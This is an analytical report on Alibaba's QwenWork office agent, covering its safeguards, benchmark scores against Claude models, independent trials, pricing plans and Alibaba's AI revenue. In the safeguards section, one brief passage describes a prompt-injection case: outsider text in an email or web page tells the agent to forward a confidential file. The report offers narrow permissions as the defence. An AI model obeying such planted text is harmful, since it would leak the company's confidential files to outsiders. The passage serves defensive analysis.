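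The scores support Alibaba Cloud's advice to leave routine operations to scripts, although Toolathlon and OSWorld contain different tasks, so comparing their scores directly would be unfair.

### Permissions and safeguards

An agent with access to email and company software can make expensive mistakes. Alibaba Cloud cites errors in customs declarations and in listing new products. 郑玄 (2026), in *阿里整合 AI 办公力量后，千问办公怎么打这场大战？*, argues that companies now need agents that work within identity and permission limits and keep records for audits.

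Users must authorise access first. Before Xiao Q could create an online document, DoNews' tester had to connect DingTalk and then authorise the collaboration space to use the DingTalk account, a sensible second step because other people share the space. In Feishu, the company sets the application's permissions and which data it can access, so adding the bot to a group does not automatically give it access to the company's files. The international edition also needs authorisation before it operates a computer or changes local files, and its Awareness memory is off until the user turns it on.

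At the September event, Alibaba also launched a security centre, which manages the agent's data access, tool use and tasks. According to 象先志, a sandbox sets the boundaries before a task starts. During the task, the system can ask for approval or block a high-risk operation. Afterwards, the company has a log and a way to recover from errors.

Suppose an agent has to update a price list and email it to 50 customers. The sandbox can keep the agent out of the payroll folder, but it can't prevent a wrong price because it must let the agent edit the list. An approval step before sending gives an employee the chance to notice the mistake. If nobody does, the log shows which customers received the email, and the recovery function may restore the old list but can't recall the emails.

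Approval works best when the system asks rarely, because an employee who has to confirm every file the agent opens will soon confirm without reading. But a rule that covers only payments would not cover email. Deciding what counts as high-risk is difficult for Alibaba, and the right answer will differ between a law firm and an online shop.

Scheduled tasks make approval harder still, because there may be nobody to ask at two in the morning. The agent can wait until someone arrives, which loses the benefit of working overnight, or the company can give permission in advance. Advance permission is reasonable for reading sales figures and writing a draft, but much riskier for changing prices or contacting customers.

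Alibaba applies some of the same ideas to what it calls digital employees, agents with standing duties. Each one has a name, a department, a person responsible for it, a job description and a defined range of permissions. The company can disable it, and the system records its work. A separate identity helps when something goes wrong, because if an agent worked through an employee's own account, the company might struggle to tell which changes the employee had made. Colleagues can also contact the person responsible for the agent.

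Skills need their own check because a shared skill can direct many people's agents. Skills made with Alibaba Cloud's automation console must pass a security check before anyone can publish them. A check like this can catch dangerous instructions, but a safe skill can still calculate a tax wrongly, so the team that uses it has to test the results.

An agent that reads emails and web pages may also come across text written by an outsider that says to forward a confidential file, and the model can treat it as part of its instructions. Narrow permissions help even then, because an agent can't send a file it can't access. This is a good reason to give a digital employee only the connectors its job requires, even though setting them up one by one takes longer.

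### The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6

Reports of the August launch repeated a claim that the office version outperforms Claude Opus 4.6. 0dev's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8-Flash for Qwen Office* includes this claim and says the model has "hundreds of billions of parameters". Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters, even counting the lookup tables and the drafting layer. The phrase "hundreds of billions" may come from translating the Chinese term 千亿级, which means on the scale of 100 billion.

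The model card supports the main claim for Flash-Next, with some important gaps. It has scores for both models on 16 tests, and Flash-Next leads on 15. Five of the 16 appear in the coding and office tables above, and these are the others:

| Test | Task | Flash-Next | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | Follow detailed instructions | 81.3 | 62.5 | +18.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.7 | 91.3 | +0.4 |
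| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard questions in many subjects | 35.9 | 40.0 | −4.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve competitive programming problems | 91.9 | 88.8 | +3.1 |
| ClawEval-MM | Use tools with images, best of three attempts | 64.4 | 52.5 | +11.9 |
| AndroidWorld | Operate a phone | 84.5 | 62.0 | +22.5 |
| ERQA | Reason about physical situations | 72.3 | 40.8 | +31.5 |
| LVBench | Understand long videos | 76.6 | 63.0 | +13.6 |
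| RealWorldQA | Answer questions about real-world images | 88.5 | 73.9 | +14.6 |
| MathVision | Solve mathematics problems with pictures | 90.6 | 65.5 | +25.1 |
| CharXiv | Interpret scientific charts | 84.6 | 66.0 | +18.6 |

Some of the leads are too small to matter. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a 0.4-point lead is less than one question. The half-point lead on NL2Repo-Bench is similarly small. The largest leads are in tests with images, which matter in an office product because an agent has to read charts and scanned pages. ERQA, however, covers embodied robotics, which few office workers need help with.

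Flash-Next loses only on Humanity's Last Exam, which depends heavily on specialist knowledge. An office agent can often look up facts the model doesn't know, so this weakness probably matters less in QwenWork than it would in a chatbot without search. It could still matter to a lawyer or scientist whose question takes expertise to understand.

Qwen3.8-Flash's nine-point lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro is hard to interpret because the two models may have been given different tasks in different harnesses. Qwen corrected faulty tasks in the test and ran the other models on the corrected version in Claude Code, but took Opus 4.6's score from the official published results. Some of the lead could come from the corrections.

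There is also no Opus 4.6 score for DeepSWE, Toolathlon, OSWorld 2.0 or Agents' Last Exam. These are among the most relevant tests for a product meant to work on its own for long periods. The office results support Alibaba's case better, with Flash-Next leading by 5.7 points on CoWorkBench and 19.1 on JobBench.

Flash-Next had caught up with Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic flagship, on most of the tests Alibaba chose, which is impressive for a cheap default model. Anthropic had already released stronger models by the time of the launch, so a user who needs the best available agent for a difficult job would have to compare Flash-Next with newer models.

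## Independent tests of Standard mode and Qwen3.8-Flash since September 2026

Huang Xiaobin, who writes for the Chinese tech outlet 蓝字计划, tried both modes on nine brokers' reports on Alibaba to test the 95% figure on a real job. Each mode had to produce a Word report, then a one-page slide ready to present. 钛媒体 published the trial on 14 September.

Brokers' reports are hard for an agent to work with. They repeat the same company results but their conclusions differ, so the agent has to tell where they disagree and where they only repeat each other. It also has to avoid comparing profit figures that cover different years or use different definitions.

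### One job in both modes

Standard mode took 10 minutes and 24 seconds to write its report, which had 69 paragraphs and two tables. It dropped the disguised duplicate and arranged the other eight reports by subject instead of summarising them one by one. It grouped the profit forecasts, gave their range as 91.8 billion to 128.4 billion yuan, and included a warning that the brokers did not all measure profit the same way.

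Huang could quickly see what the brokers were discussing, but the report had little on why they disagreed or what they had assumed. Huang advises anyone quoting a figure from such a report to ask the agent for the source and check it first.

The slide took another 3 minutes and 17 seconds. It had four headline figures at the top and the sources at the bottom, but the text in between was so small that Huang had to lean in to read it on a computer, and it would have been unreadable in a meeting room. Huang found Standard mode's work usable but thought it could be better.

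Advanced mode also caught the duplicate. Its report first listed the broker, subject, date and rating of each of the eight documents. It then identified Huatai's profit forecast as the highest and Guosen's as more cautious, with a gap of nearly 40 billion yuan between them. It attributed the gap mainly to different assumptions about cloud profit margins and spending on Alibaba's AI lab. An analyst would want this information, but would still have to check the explanation against the two brokers' reports.

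Advanced mode took 10 minutes and 18 seconds to make the slide, about three times as long as Standard mode. It used part of that time to check and repair the layout. Its slide was more detailed and had a dark bar at the bottom for the main conclusions.

Standard mode may still be quicker for the slide alone, if the user can cut the small text in under seven minutes. But for the report, the user would have to go back through the brokers' reports by hand to find the reasons for a 40-billion-yuan gap, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

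### How far one trial goes

Huang's trial shows that Standard mode can complete a job with several documents, but not how often it does so. A mode that succeeded on only half of such jobs would still pass a single trial half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that Standard mode's success rate is above 95% would take 59 successes in a row on randomly chosen tasks.

Each mode also ran only once, and a model's work varies between runs. Huang mentions that Standard mode checked and repaired its own work too, so another run might have produced a cleaner slide. Huang was the only judge and knew which mode had made each slide.

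A bigger difficulty is that nobody outside Alibaba knows which side of the 95% line this job falls on. Huang chose it because it looked simple but was fairly complicated. Alibaba would expect a thin report from Standard mode if the job counts as a complex task. If it counts as a daily task, whether the result passes depends on how much the user minds editing a slide. Without a definition of "complex", the test can't contradict Alibaba's claim either way.

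### Changing the harness and changing the model

*一次模型测评后，我开始重新理解WorkBuddy* (徐婷, 2026), published on 8 October, describes a trial of the hosted Qwen3.8-Flash outside QwenWork. A team gave Qwen3.8-Flash and two competing models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and U2-Flash, the same two jobs. These were a match-three puzzle game and a long report on the phone industry, based on material with planted errors such as wrong units and figures attributed to the wrong company.

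Qwen3.8-Flash did badly at first. Its list of new phones for 2026 included older models such as Huawei's Pura 80, and it got some of Huawei's financial figures wrong. It supplied the game as plain text that the testers had to save by hand, and the scoring didn't work.

But the comparison was unfair because the competing models had run in Tencent's WorkBuddy, where they could search the web, open files and run code, while Qwen3.8-Flash had only a chat window on a demonstration site. The team then repeated both jobs with Qwen3.8-Flash in WorkBuddy. This time the model opened the report by listing seven errors in the material, each cross-checked, and finished all eight chapters. It also read the game's error logs, corrected the code and produced a game that was fun to play.

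The model failed in the chat window because it couldn't look up phones released after its training or run the game to find that the score was stuck. The article clearly favours WorkBuddy, and a second attempt can go better by luck, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Tests of the bare model therefore probably underestimate Standard mode, though they don't show whether QwenWork's harness is as good as WorkBuddy's.

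The team had wanted to use QwenWork, but when they tried to select Qwen3.8-Flash in the desktop program, QwenWork's answer was that users could not choose the underlying model in a conversation and that access depended on the account, version and point of entry. Huang's menu in September showed the model's name next to Standard mode. Either the menus differed or QwenWork's answer was wrong.

In November, the outlet AIX财经 ran four jobs in QwenWork with Qwen3.8-Max and with a preview of Qwen4-Max, and ran the same jobs in WorkBuddy for comparison (*千问办公换上Qwen4，WorkBuddy慌不慌？*, TMTPost). The trial did not include Standard mode, but the results show how much the model matters inside QwenWork. A research report on Nvidia took nearly two hours with Qwen3.8-Max and 11 minutes with the Qwen4-Max preview. WorkBuddy took 13 minutes and produced a deeper analysis.

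Qwen4-Max, the newer model, was not better at every job. One job was a marketing plan for a duck-neck snack brand, built around a popular television show. A competing brand had already signed one of the show's stars. Qwen3.8-Max's plan took this into account, but Qwen4-Max's plan included hiring the same star. A user who looked only at the time and the layout would have missed this mistake.

### Scores from outside evaluators

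Artificial Analysis tested Flash-Next, the open-weight version, outside QwenWork. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives it 40 points on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 32 for Claude Sonnet 5, a model Anthropic released in June. These are the results most relevant to office work:

| Measure | What it covers | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
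|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Real-world work tasks (Elo rating) | 1,647 | 1,308 |
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work by agents (Elo rating) | 1,587 | 1,178 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows in business software | 56% | 32% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about professional documents | 16% | 9% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reasoning over long texts | 80% | 77% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual reliability, from −100 to 100 | −10 | −4 |
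| Output per task | Tokens, including reasoning | 108,000 | 44,000 |
| Time per task | Time spent generating | 24 min 15 s | 7 min 14 s |
| Cost per task | At API prices | $0.37 | $1.79 |

By the usual Elo formula, Flash-Next's 339-point lead on GDPval-AA means its work would win about 88% of head-to-head comparisons. This result strongly supports Alibaba's decision to use this family of models for office tasks, and it is more convincing than Alibaba's own benchmark scores because Alibaba did not run the tests.

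The scores are still far below 95%. Flash-Next reached 56% on workflows in business software and only 16% on GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf uses all-pass scoring, so an answer that misses one requirement scores zero. These tests are probably harder than most office requests, but they suggest that any success rate for Standard mode will depend heavily on how strict the pass mark is.

The negative score for factual reliability means Flash-Next gave more wrong answers than right ones on that test, which has no penalty for declining to answer. An agent with web search can avoid many of these errors. The outdated phones in the October trial are an example of what happens without web search.

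Flash-Next was much cheaper per task than Claude Sonnet 5 even though it wrote almost two and a half times as many tokens, two thirds of them reasoning. It also took more than three times as long. Its output speed was only 10% lower, at 54 tokens a second, so most of the delay came from writing more. Alibaba's claim of a 75% token saving is about the office version, so it doesn't contradict these results. But since the model's output is long by default, the saving must come from the office tuning, the harness or a wasteful baseline.

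The 108,000 output tokens are also about seven times the 15,000 in the hypothetical 30-step job described earlier. On work that needs this much reasoning, output would account for a larger share of the credits than in that example.

GDPval-AA offers the closest comparison with Qwen3.8-Max. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives Qwen3.8-Max 1,739 points, 92 more than Flash-Next. That gap would mean winning about 63% of direct comparisons, though the two ratings date from different times and possibly different versions of the test. Qwen3.8-Max reached that score by taking 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor. Its input grew 15-fold with less than five times as many steps, a real example of the steep growth that rereading causes.

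The overall index scores cannot be compared reliably, because the tasks in the index have almost certainly changed. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* lists the flagship's September release at 34 points, which would put it below Flash-Next. It also lists a cost of $10.03 per task, about nine times the figure at the August launch, although token prices are the same.

Results from smaller coding tests are mixed. In MindStudio's *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next Benchmarks*, Flash-Next scored 56 out of 80 on KingBench, while GLM 5.3 Flash scored 63. Nearly all of the gap came from web interfaces and 3D graphics, a weakness that matters to QwenWork users who want web pages. Both models got full marks on mathematics and multi-stage agent tasks, so those results can't show which model is better at them.

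SemiAnalysis measures Flash-Next by replaying the pattern of real agent sessions with synthetic text in place of the original content. This shows how fast a server can run the model, but not the quality of its work, because the test has no task for the model to get right or wrong.

### Trouble on long tasks

Some people who run Flash-Next on their own machines have found it slow to finish. On Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, one user reported that the model made many mistakes in 90% of its first attempts. It would write a simple web page with several syntax errors, then find that it had included the same tag twice. It sometimes spent ten minutes rechecking something it had already written correctly. Another user asked it for automated software tests, and six of the 24 it wrote failed. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B did the same job without a mistake.

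Both users had compressed the model. At 16 bits per number, its 180 billion parameters fill about 360 GB, more than most personal machines can hold. The first user stored them at four bits, which reduces this to about 90 GB, and the second user stored them at one bit. Rounding the parameters so coarsely, especially to one bit, can cause errors that the original model would not make. The first user also suspected the compression, but had seen the same habits in an uncompressed Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters.

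MindStudio likewise found Qwen3.8-27B more reliable on long, complex agent tasks and Flash-Next faster. Its comparison also used a compressed, 4-bit copy of Flash-Next. Alibaba's own scores put Flash-Next ahead of the 27B model on most agent tests, so compression may explain much of the difference.

0dev's *User Reports Extreme Verbosity and Long Thinking Times in Qwen 3.8* summarises a forum post reporting that Flash-Next spent up to 13 minutes reasoning about a single coding request. This is consistent with the high token count Artificial Analysis measured.

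One Hugging Face user also complained that the local software's output dropped from 20 tokens a second to one after about 35,000 tokens of context, and could not find the cause. The hypothetical job would pass that length at its ninth step. If each of the remaining 22 steps needed 500 tokens of output, generating that output would take about three hours instead of nine minutes. QwenWork users rely on Alibaba's servers, so they should not encounter this fault. The errors and circular reasoning are more relevant to them, but only tests inside QwenWork can show whether the office version has the same problems.

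### How to test the 95% figure

Such a test should start with tasks that people really have. Employees at several companies could write down, for a week, every task they would like to hand over, and the testers could then draw 400 at random. This would be fairer than using QwenWork's own records, which are convenient but would make the agent look better than it is, because users soon stop asking for things that fail. Some companies would refuse to share confidential work, so the results would not cover those tasks.

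Before any run, the person who needs the work should write down what counts as a pass. For the brokers' reports, a pass might require that the agent counts eight independent reports, every figure matches its source, the document explains the largest disagreement, and people at the back of a meeting room can read the slide. Standard mode would have failed that test in September. It might have passed if the user had asked only for an accurate summary to edit. The criteria should also limit the time spent on corrections, for example to five minutes.

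Each task should then run three times in each mode to show whether failures are limited to certain tasks. With a 95% success rate, Standard mode might always fail on the same 5% of tasks, and users could learn which ones to avoid. Or it might fail one time in 20 on any task, in which case users would have to check everything and only about 86% of tasks would succeed in all three runs.

Running the same tasks in Advanced mode would show when switching helps. If Standard mode failed on 40 of the 400 tasks and Advanced mode completed 25 of those, both modes would have failed on the other 15, where switching would only use more credits.

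The judges should not know which mode produced a file. They should record the minutes they spend checking and correcting it and the credits used, including those for failed runs. The testers need to finish within a few days and note the model's name and version, since Alibaba can change the model behind a mode.

The test would require 2,400 runs in total. At the July trial's average of 250 credits per job, the runs would use 600,000 credits, and judging them at ten minutes each would take 400 hours. That is too much for a journalist with a subscription but would be a modest expense for Alibaba. With 400 tasks, the margin of error would be about two percentage points for a measured success rate of 95% and about three for 90%. A result of 90% would therefore be enough to show that Alibaba's figure was too high for that group of users.

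## What users pay and how the modes changed, August to December 2026

Alibaba sells its office AI in four ways, and their prices are easy to mix up.

| Way of paying | Where it works | Price | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwenWork subscription | QwenWork | 78 yuan a month in August | Probably 2,000 credits a month |
| Office assistant plans | Qwen app | 19, 49 or 128 yuan a month | 2, 5 or 20 times the free allowance |
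| Token Plan | QwenWork, Qwen app and coding tools | 39 to 312 yuan a month | 20,000 to 200,000 credits a month |
| API | Developers' own software | About $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens | Qwen3.8-Flash, billed by use |

Some of Alibaba's plans share names with QwenWork's modes. Alibaba calls the 19-yuan plan in the Qwen app 高级, the word it also uses for QwenWork's Advanced mode. The Token Plan's Standard tier is unrelated to Standard mode.

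### QwenWork's own subscription

The 78-yuan price was a discount for the public beta, according to 第一新声's *一年最高1499元，千问上线付费会员，豆包之后又一款国民AI向办公场景要钱* (2026). Tencent's WorkBuddy started at 99 yuan for individuals.

The figure of 2,000 credits is inferred from 智东西's July trial, when the cheaper personal plan included that many a month. At the trial's average of 250 credits per job, a job would cost nearly 10 yuan. If Standard mode cut credits per job by 75%, the saving Alibaba claims for tokens, the subscription would cover 32 jobs a month instead of eight, at about 2.4 yuan each. But the launch announcement carried by 紫牛新闻 gave no credit rate for either mode, so users have to run a job to find out how many credits it uses.

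QwenWork's free credits are better suited to a trial than to regular use. Users get the 2,000 sign-up credits only once, and the daily bonus lasted only for the first week of the beta. In the Qwen app, free users get about 13 uses of the office assistant a day. Someone with one small office job a day may never need to pay for the Qwen app, but would use up QwenWork's free credits in about eight days at the July average.

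Credits were still fairly new to users of QoderWork, QwenWork's predecessor. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Billing*, Alibaba introduced credit quotas for its Chinese Qoder products, including QoderWork, on 20 May. Existing subscribers kept their old price until their contracts ended.

### The Qwen app's plans and Doubao

Alibaba added the office assistant to the Qwen app on 7 August and began selling paid plans for it three days later. ByteDance had introduced paid plans for its assistant, Doubao, on 24 June. A commentary on the Chinese news site Sina, 科技头版's *阿里千问开始收费，比豆包便宜好几倍* (2026), puts Alibaba's three prices at about a quarter of ByteDance's, which is correct if the cheapest plan is compared with the cheapest, and so on up. But the plans don't offer the same increase in allowance. Matching them by that increase gives a much smaller gap:

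| Allowance compared with free use | Qwen app, per month | Doubao, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 yuan | – |
| 5 times | 49 yuan | 68 yuan |
| 20 times | 128 yuan | 200 yuan |
| 50 times | – | 500 yuan |

On this basis, the Qwen app is 28% cheaper at five times the free allowance and 36% cheaper at 20 times. Even this comparison is rough, because each company multiplies its own free allowance. If Doubao's is larger, its 68-yuan plan could be the better deal.

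ByteDance also gives subscribers a better model. Doubao's office mode runs Doubao 2.1 Pro for them and 2.1 Turbo for free users, according to 新京报's *豆包专业版上线* (2026). All three paid plans for the Qwen app include Alibaba's newest flagship model.

Doubao's plans include video, while Alibaba sells it separately. Qwen app users get ten free video credits a day. Extra credits cost from 26 yuan for 10 to 968 yuan for 500 and expire after three months, according to 凤凰网. People who mostly make slides therefore don't pay for video they don't need. But adding a 50-credit video pack to the 49-yuan plan brings that month's total to 165 yuan, more than twice the price of Doubao's cheapest plan.

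Alibaba and ByteDance both offer student discounts. From 9 September, university students and teachers could pay Alibaba 9.9 yuan instead of 19, or 25 instead of 49, for six months, according to 财经网's *千问APP上线学生、教师优惠* (2026). ByteDance charges students 38 yuan for its 68-yuan plan.

Paying for a year in advance saves very little on the larger Qwen app plans, which makes it a poor deal while prices are changing this quickly. The cheapest plan costs 200 yuan a year, 12% less than 12 monthly payments, but the saving is only 2% on the most expensive plan, at 1,499 yuan.

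### The Token Plan before and after 9 November

The Token Plan began as a subscription for developers, but its credits also work in QwenWork and the Qwen app. On 9 November, Alibaba gave subscribers to the three cheaper tiers 74% to 78% more credits at the same price. It cut the Pro tier's price by 37.5% and raised its allowance by 11%. The figures come from 北京商报's *千问AI平台上调Token Plan个人版订阅额度* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

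| Tier | Monthly price | Monthly credits | Credits per yuan before | Credits per yuan after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 39 yuan | 11,500 → 20,000 | 295 | 513 |
| Essential | 79 yuan | 25,500 → 45,000 | 323 | 570 |
| Standard | 139 yuan | 45,000 → 80,000 | 324 | 576 |
| Pro | 499 → 312 yuan | 180,000 → 200,000 | 361 | 641 |

Pro's credits per yuan also rose by 78%, but Pro subscribers save money, while everyone else gets more credits. A Lite user who never used more than 8,000 credits a month gained nothing.

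Existing subscribers received the higher allowance immediately, and Alibaba did not reset the credits they had already used. A Lite subscriber who had used 10,000 of the old 11,500 credits therefore had 10,000 left instead of 1,500. Pro subscribers started paying the lower price at their next billing cycle.

More credits per yuan make work cheaper only if each task still uses the same number of credits:

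cost of a task in yuan = credits per task ÷ credits per yuan

The hypothetical 30-step job used about 62 credits at the rates for Qwen3.6-Plus. On the Lite tier, its cost fell from 0.21 yuan to 0.12. If the job had gone up to 108 credits, it would still cost 0.21 yuan. Alibaba can raise the number of credits a task uses without changing the subscription price. Users can also raise it by switching to a stronger model or letting the model reason for longer.

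Alibaba recently retired the preview of Qwen4-Max and now sends requests for it to the finished model. The preview had a temporary discount and the finished model does not, so Alibaba Cloud warns that calls may cost more than before. A subscriber who changed no settings could have gained credits from the November increase and then lost some of the benefit to the higher cost of calls.

A discount also cuts the credits that Qwen3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max use by 60% between 22:00 and 08:00, so a 62-credit job would need about 25. This is a bigger saving than the November increase, but it may be hard to use because the plan's terms allow only interactive use in coding and agent tools and forbid automated scripts and batch jobs. It is unclear whether a QwenWork report scheduled for 02:00 counts as interactive.

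Subscribers who run out of credits can buy an extra pack or upgrade to a higher tier. A pack of 20,000 credits costs 100 yuan, more than two and a half times the price of a month of Lite, which includes the same number of credits. Upgrading is usually much better value. Halfway through the month, moving from Lite to Essential costs 20 yuan and adds 12,500 credits, or 625 per yuan compared with 200 for the pack. But an upgrade adds very few credits near the end of the month, and subscribers can't return to a cheaper tier until their subscription expires.

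Alibaba had already removed a weekly limit on 22 September, so subscribers can now spend most of a month's credits on one large project. This suits office work that comes in bursts.

Alibaba uses what Personal Edition subscribers send to the models, and what the models produce, to improve its services and models. If subscribers stop using the plan, Alibaba gets no new material from them but can still use what it has already collected. A lawyer who wants an agent to read a client's contracts should probably not use Personal Edition.

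### Two kinds of credit

A Token Plan credit and a QwenWork credit are probably not worth the same. QwenWork's subscription gives about 26 credits per yuan if 78 yuan buys 2,000. Before the November increase, the Token Plan's Essential tier gave 25,500 credits for 79 yuan, nearly 13 times as many per yuan, and it now gives 22 times as many. If one credit bought the same amount of work in both, users would have little reason to choose QwenWork's subscription.

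Alibaba may charge more Token Plan credits for a job in QwenWork, or QwenWork's own credits may each cover more tokens. QwenWork's subscription may also pay for services other than the model, such as web page hosting. In any of these cases, a QwenWork subscriber can't use the 62-credit estimate to work out how many jobs 2,000 credits will cover. The 250-credit average from July is a better guide, although it comes from only four jobs and predates Standard mode.

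For the same reason, someone who already has a Token Plan should run one typical job in QwenWork and check how many credits it uses before cancelling a QwenWork subscription. Alibaba Cloud lists the credits used by each request in the subscriber's console.

### The API price

Qwen3.8-Flash is reported to cost $0.15 or $0.16 per million fresh input tokens and $0.47 per million output tokens through the API. The one-cent difference in the input price may come from converting a price in yuan. These prices are about a thirteenth of what Alibaba charged for Qwen3.8-Max at its launch, which was $2 for input and $6 for output.

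With the usual discount for automatic caching, the input for the 30-step job costs the same as 356,000 uncached tokens. Adding 15,000 output tokens brings the total to about 6 cents with Qwen3.8-Flash and 80 cents with Qwen3.8-Max, if both need the same number of steps. Harder tasks cost more, such as those on which Artificial Analysis measured an average of 37 cents.

Six cents is a little over 0.4 yuan, more than three times the 0.12 yuan the job would cost on the Lite tier at Qwen3.6-Plus rates. Qwen3.8-Flash may use credits at a different rate, but the subscription is probably cheaper for anyone who uses most of the allowance. The API suits irregular or automated work better, because developers pay only for what they use and the Token Plan's ban on scripts doesn't apply.

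QwenWork subscribers don't pay API prices, but the gap between the two models' API prices helps explain the change of default. If Alibaba's own costs differ by a similar ratio, moving a routine job from Qwen3.8-Max to Qwen3.8-Flash saves the company most of the cost of running the model.

### The menu from August to December

At the August launch, Alibaba planned to reduce QwenWork's menu to two modes, but by November the menu was longer than the one it had replaced.

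| Date | Choices in QwenWork |
|---|---|
| Early August | Economy, Basic, Advanced and Flagship tiers, plus Qwen3.8-Max |
| 26 August | Standard and Advanced modes introduced to replace the tiers |
| Mid-September | Standard and Advanced, with Qwen3.8-Max and other named models below them |
| November | A list of ten models opened to users, including Qwen4-Max |

The November list also included models from other Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. Alibaba may have found that some customers want a particular model and don't trust a mode that doesn't name its model to provide it. These customers again have to choose by trial and error, as they did with the old tiers, but now from ten models.

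Another approach is the Token Plan's "auto" setting, which picks a model for each request to balance quality and cost. This works well for separate questions but could be expensive in a long agent job, because every change of model loses the cache. Alibaba could avoid this by keeping one model for the whole job, but the setting would then have to estimate the job's difficulty at the start, much as a user does when choosing between Standard and Advanced.

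Version 2.0, released on 9 November, probably affected credit use more than the menu did. It introduced tasks that start automatically after an event, such as a message from a particular person or a new approval request (财经网, *千问办公2.0发布，首个支持多人与Agent协作的Team Agent来了*, 2026). For example, a regional manager can have the agent check the stock list and fill in a transfer request whenever a shop reports a shortage. With five shortages a day, the agent runs five times, compared with 144 times if it checks the group every ten minutes.

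Users of version 2.0 can also mark several passages in a document and submit all their corrections in one request, so the agent rereads the conversation fewer times. Making ten small changes to a long report this way could cost much less in any mode.

The update does not seem to have changed the model behind Standard mode. 财经网 describes the update as QwenWork's largest since the launch and lists the new functions, but mentions no new model for either mode. In late November, Alibaba Cloud's list of Token Plan models included Qwen4-Max, but Qwen3.8-Flash was still the newest Qwen Flash model. 数智前线's *千问办公多端月活第一背后* (2026), a long report on QwenWork published on 2 December, covers version 2.0 and the product's growth but does not mention a replacement for the model.

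Standard mode therefore most likely still ran Qwen3.8-Flash in early December. A Flash model from the Qwen4 family would be the obvious successor, since Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture. Users might notice that change, because the September menu showed the model's name beside Standard mode. They would be less likely to notice if Alibaba retrained the office version and kept the name.

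## How QwenWork fits Alibaba's AI revenue strategy

QwenWork belongs to AI Labs and Applications, a division whose revenue equalled 1.6% of Alibaba's total in the quarter ended 30 September 2026. The division lost 10.5 billion yuan that quarter. Alibaba formed it in the June quarter from its model labs, the Qwen consumer business and QwenWork, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). A separate division, AI Cloud and Compute Services, combines Alibaba Cloud with the chip designer T-Head and sells computing power.

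### Two quarters of results

The June figures in this table come from Alibaba's announcement, and the September figures come from *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026). Amounts are in billions of yuan, and percentages are year-over-year changes.

| Measure | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 269.0 (+9%) | 271.5 (+10%) |
| AI Cloud and Compute Services revenue | 48.4 (+45%) | 61.0 (+53%) |
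| AI-related product revenue | 12.4 (more than doubled) | 17.9 (more than doubled) |
| AI Labs and Applications revenue | 3.3 (+16%) | 4.4 (+51%) |
| Adjusted profit, whole group | 27.3 (−30%) | 32.6 (+260%) |
| Adjusted profit, cloud | 5.6 (+133%) | 8.8 (+121%) |
| Adjusted loss, AI Labs and Applications | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 (+75%) | 50.5 (+60%) |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

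Alibaba's cloud revenue includes what other parts of the company pay for computing. External cloud revenue, which counts only outside customers, grew by 45% in the June quarter and 64% in the September quarter. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* explains that a narrower measure, external recurring revenue, also excludes sales of computing equipment. That measure grew by 67%.

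AI-related products are part of the cloud business. Their buyers include AI labs that need computing power to train and run models, as well as companies in finance, cars and biotechnology.

Adjusted profit here means adjusted EBITA, which is profit before interest, tax and amortisation. It also leaves out share-based pay and write-downs of goodwill, which is why it was 27.3 billion yuan in the June quarter while operating income was 15.2 billion. Depreciation still counts as a cost, so a new server reduces adjusted profit a little each quarter for as long as Alibaba uses it, but reduces free cash flow when Alibaba pays for it.

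AI contributed little to the 260% jump in group profit. 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* attributes the rise in e-commerce profit mainly to much smaller losses in quick commerce, the rapid delivery of meals and groceries.

### Recurring revenue and the targets

Annualised recurring revenue (ARR) projects recent recurring sales over a full year, so a company can report an ARR of 10 billion yuan before it has collected that much.

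In May, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, forecast that annual recurring revenue (ARR) from AI models and applications would pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. 象先志 reports that this revenue comes from both model services and AI software, and that Wu expected it to have a higher gross margin than traditional cloud services. QwenWork subscriptions should count towards the total. ITBear's *阿里吴泳铭谈MaaS与新模型节奏 全年ARR目标不变* (2026) reports that Wu kept the full-year target in November.

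Annualised revenue from AI-related products has passed $10 billion, according to Wu's opening remarks on the November results call. The September quarter's 17.9 billion yuan, multiplied by four, is about 72 billion yuan, or $10.7 billion. But that total includes computing rented to outside AI labs, so it doesn't show whether annualised revenue from models and applications will reach 30 billion yuan.

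Wu also predicted in May that AI products would make up more than half of external cloud revenue within a year, up from 30% in the March quarter. Their share of external recurring revenue reached 49% by September. That figure excludes equipment sales, which makes it somewhat easier to reach, but the forecast still looks likely to be met.

Alibaba's long-term target is $100 billion of external cloud revenue in 2030, with a profit margin above 20%, compared with the cloud division's 14.5% in September. If AI products earned 17.9 billion yuan and made up 49% of external recurring revenue, that revenue was about 36.6 billion yuan, or $22 billion annualized. Reaching $100 billion from there would take growth of about 48% a year, or about 30% if the starting point is the whole division's revenue, including internal sales. The true requirement lies between these figures, and Wu expects cloud growth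 of 30% to 45% next year, so Alibaba has little room for a slow year.

QwenWork's own contribution is much harder to find. Wu told analysts that it had quickly become a leading agent for companies but gave no user or sales figures. According to the headline of 数智前线's December report, QwenWork ranks first in monthly users across devices. That would be a big change from June, when Alibaba's office agents had 15% of desktop visits, but the ranking doesn't measure how many users pay.

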